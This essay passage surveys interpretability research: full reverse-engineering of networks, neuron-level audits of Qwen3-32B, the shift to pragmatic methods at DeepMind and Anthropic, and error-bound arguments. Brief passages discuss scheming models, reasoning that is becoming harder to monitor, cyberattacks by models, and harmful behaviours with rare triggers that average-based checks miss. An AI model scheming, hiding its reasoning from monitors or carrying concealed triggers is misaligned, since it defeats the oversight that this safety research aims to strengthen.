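In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), Chris Olah set out the long-term hopes of Anthropic's interpretability researchers. He described their work on superposition as a foundation and discussed what they hoped to build on it once they had overcome that obstacle.

Gao gives two reasons for still aiming to fully understand networks. First, a model's outward behaviour often fits several explanations, especially when testing whether it is scheming. He compares behavioural tests to finding a bug by printing a few values at a time, whereas a debugger would expose many wrong assumptions at once. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

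His evidence is that explanations of small behaviours have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers explained how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Their circuit had more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit had over 1,500 in total. The explanation also left out the other main type of layer. Gao and his co-workers can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

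Gao acknowledges that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new circuits come from models that his group trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Randomly chosen parts of these models are also much less intelligible than the parts in the chosen circuits. He considers an interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, a plausible next goal.

A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that the goal of full understanding makes sense, because a large model contains too much detail for any person to hold in mind. Taking plenty of time to answer one question doesn't avoid the problem, the commenter argues, since being certain of the answer requires showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns it, and that means considering all the detail again. Gao grants that full understanding may be impossible but defends pursuing it as a gamble that would be very valuable if it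 succeeded.

Nick Cammarata (2026) makes the most optimistic recent argument in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire. The essay proposes studying a network's own neurons instead of using dictionaries. Researchers had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, which they attributed to superposition. Cammarata argues that most of these neurons respond to things that are related. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

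Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B count each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles." They suggest that roughly 90% of poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of a model's neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

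If this is right, the second premise of the argument for full recovery becomes much easier to satisfy. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with 25,600 such neurons each, or about 1.6 million in total. The architecture fixes this number in advance, and reading both poles of every neuron would take about 27 working years at one minute per pole. What the neurons represent still depends on the size of the network. In Cammarata's image models, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car.

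The essay presents its account as a working hypothesis, and its percentages depend on how many weak responses one includes and what one counts as a single job. The unexplained 2 to 4% would also be 65,000 to 130,000 poles, too many to support a claim that the model has no harmful aim. A list of neurons covers the units that compute, whereas a layer's representation may hold many more properties as combinations of those units' outputs.

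### The pragmatic turn

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a less hopeful conclusion about dictionaries. They tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differ from the training examples. If dictionary elements are the units the model itself uses, a detector built from them should work better on such prompts than one that can pick up accidental patterns. But detectors built from sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which also take less compute. Partly for this reason, the team reduced its basic research on sparse autoencoders.

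In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods more broadly, under difficult conditions such as scarce or mislabelled data. Sparse autoencoders beat the simpler methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers called these results substantially more negative than their earlier ones and warned that accurate reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness.

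Linear probes also beat published sparse autoencoders on all five datasets in the tests by Joshi and colleagues. These comparisons are evidence against treating current dictionaries as lists of the model's own units. They provide little evidence about whether dictionaries can help discover something unexpected, because every test starts with labels for a known concept. A probe can use those labels directly, so we shouldn't expect a method trained without them to usually win.

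In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on AI safety. They measure progress on tasks with a checkable result. They recommend starting each task with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only if these fail. They also accept curiosity-driven work, but suggest limiting its time and checking its results on a practical task.

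Nanda had explained the reasons in an interview earlier that year. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, summarises them by saying that the obstacles to a deep and reliable understanding of models are too great to overcome before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. Nanda said in the interview that he saw no realistic way to understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want. He does not expect any other single method to guarantee safety either, which leaves partial evidence from several methods.

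Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that his team historically focused mainly on understanding networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. Over the past year, it has prioritized research that could help safety work immediately or within about 6 to 18 months, and describing models at other levels of abstraction.

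Models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they compute. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers also need to find the causes of specific incidents, such as cyberattacks by models on real systems. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what was happening inside the model when it acted. That is a question about what was present in the model, which a few well-tested features may be able to answer.

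These reasons concern urgency and do not show that complete decomposition is impossible. Because of them, the team that extracted 34 million elements from Claude 3 Sonnet no longer treats complete decomposition as its main goal. Progress towards it will probably slow unless others pursue it or AI systems do much of the work.

Concept-based recovery is a more theoretical version of the same choice. Its best evidence is the n + 2 theorem of Rajendran and colleagues, which gives a stronger guarantee than a good probe score if its assumptions hold. A pragmatic researcher usually has no such guarantee, but can test a probe directly on the task. Neither approach supports claims about concepts the researcher did not choose.

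### Between one feature and all of them

One middle course is to leave part of a representation unexplained and limit how much that part can do. Write the representation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the dictionary's reconstruction and e is the error. Suppose that the next layer triggers some behaviour when a weighted sum w·x exceeds a threshold t. Since w·e can't be larger than ‖w‖‖e‖, the behaviour is impossible whenever

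w·x̂ + ‖w‖‖e‖ < t.

If w has length 1 and the listed features contribute 4, an error of length 5 can raise the total to at most 9, which is below a threshold of 10. The interpreter can then rule out the behaviour on that input without knowing what the error contains. An error of length 7 could raise the total to 11, so the interpreter could not rule out the behaviour from the error's length alone.

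This reasoning weakens quickly over many layers. If each of 20 layers can double an error, the error can grow by a factor of 2²⁰, or about a million. Actual effects are usually far smaller than this worst case, so researchers tend to measure them instead. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports one such measurement from Goodfire. In models that use only some of their parts for each token, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by 2.9%.

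An average of this kind puts almost no limit on rare behaviour. Suppose that, for one token in a million, removing the part makes the loss ten times as large. If those tokens had a typical loss before the removal, the average loss rises by only 0.0009%. A harmful behaviour with a rare trigger could therefore depend entirely on activations that seem negligible on ordinary text.

Another middle course is to recover everything relevant to one behaviour. Gao's group keeps a proposed circuit intact and replaces every other component's activity with its average, a procedure called mean ablation. If the model still performs the task, the circuit is sufficient for it. In the task about Mary and John, every sentence contains two names and needs one of them as the answer, so an average over such sentences would still carry this information into the ablated components. The group therefore averages over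 the whole training text, which removes more of it.

This supports the limited claim that nothing outside the circuit is necessary for the behaviour on the tested inputs. It does not show that the other components are idle in the intact model. Some components can also take over when a researcher disables others, and the reply to Gao gives this self-repair as a reason such arguments are difficult in practice. Gao regards a stricter method, causal scrubbing, as the next step. It swaps internal activity between inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour stays the same.

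Another reader of Gao's essay, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might explain a model on many small sets of inputs without ever finding one explanation that holds for all of them. These separate explanations could support useful claims about particular behaviours. To claim that a model has no harmful aim, though, researchers would also have to show that the sets together cover every input the model might receive, and they would be most likely to miss inputs that contain an unknown trigger.
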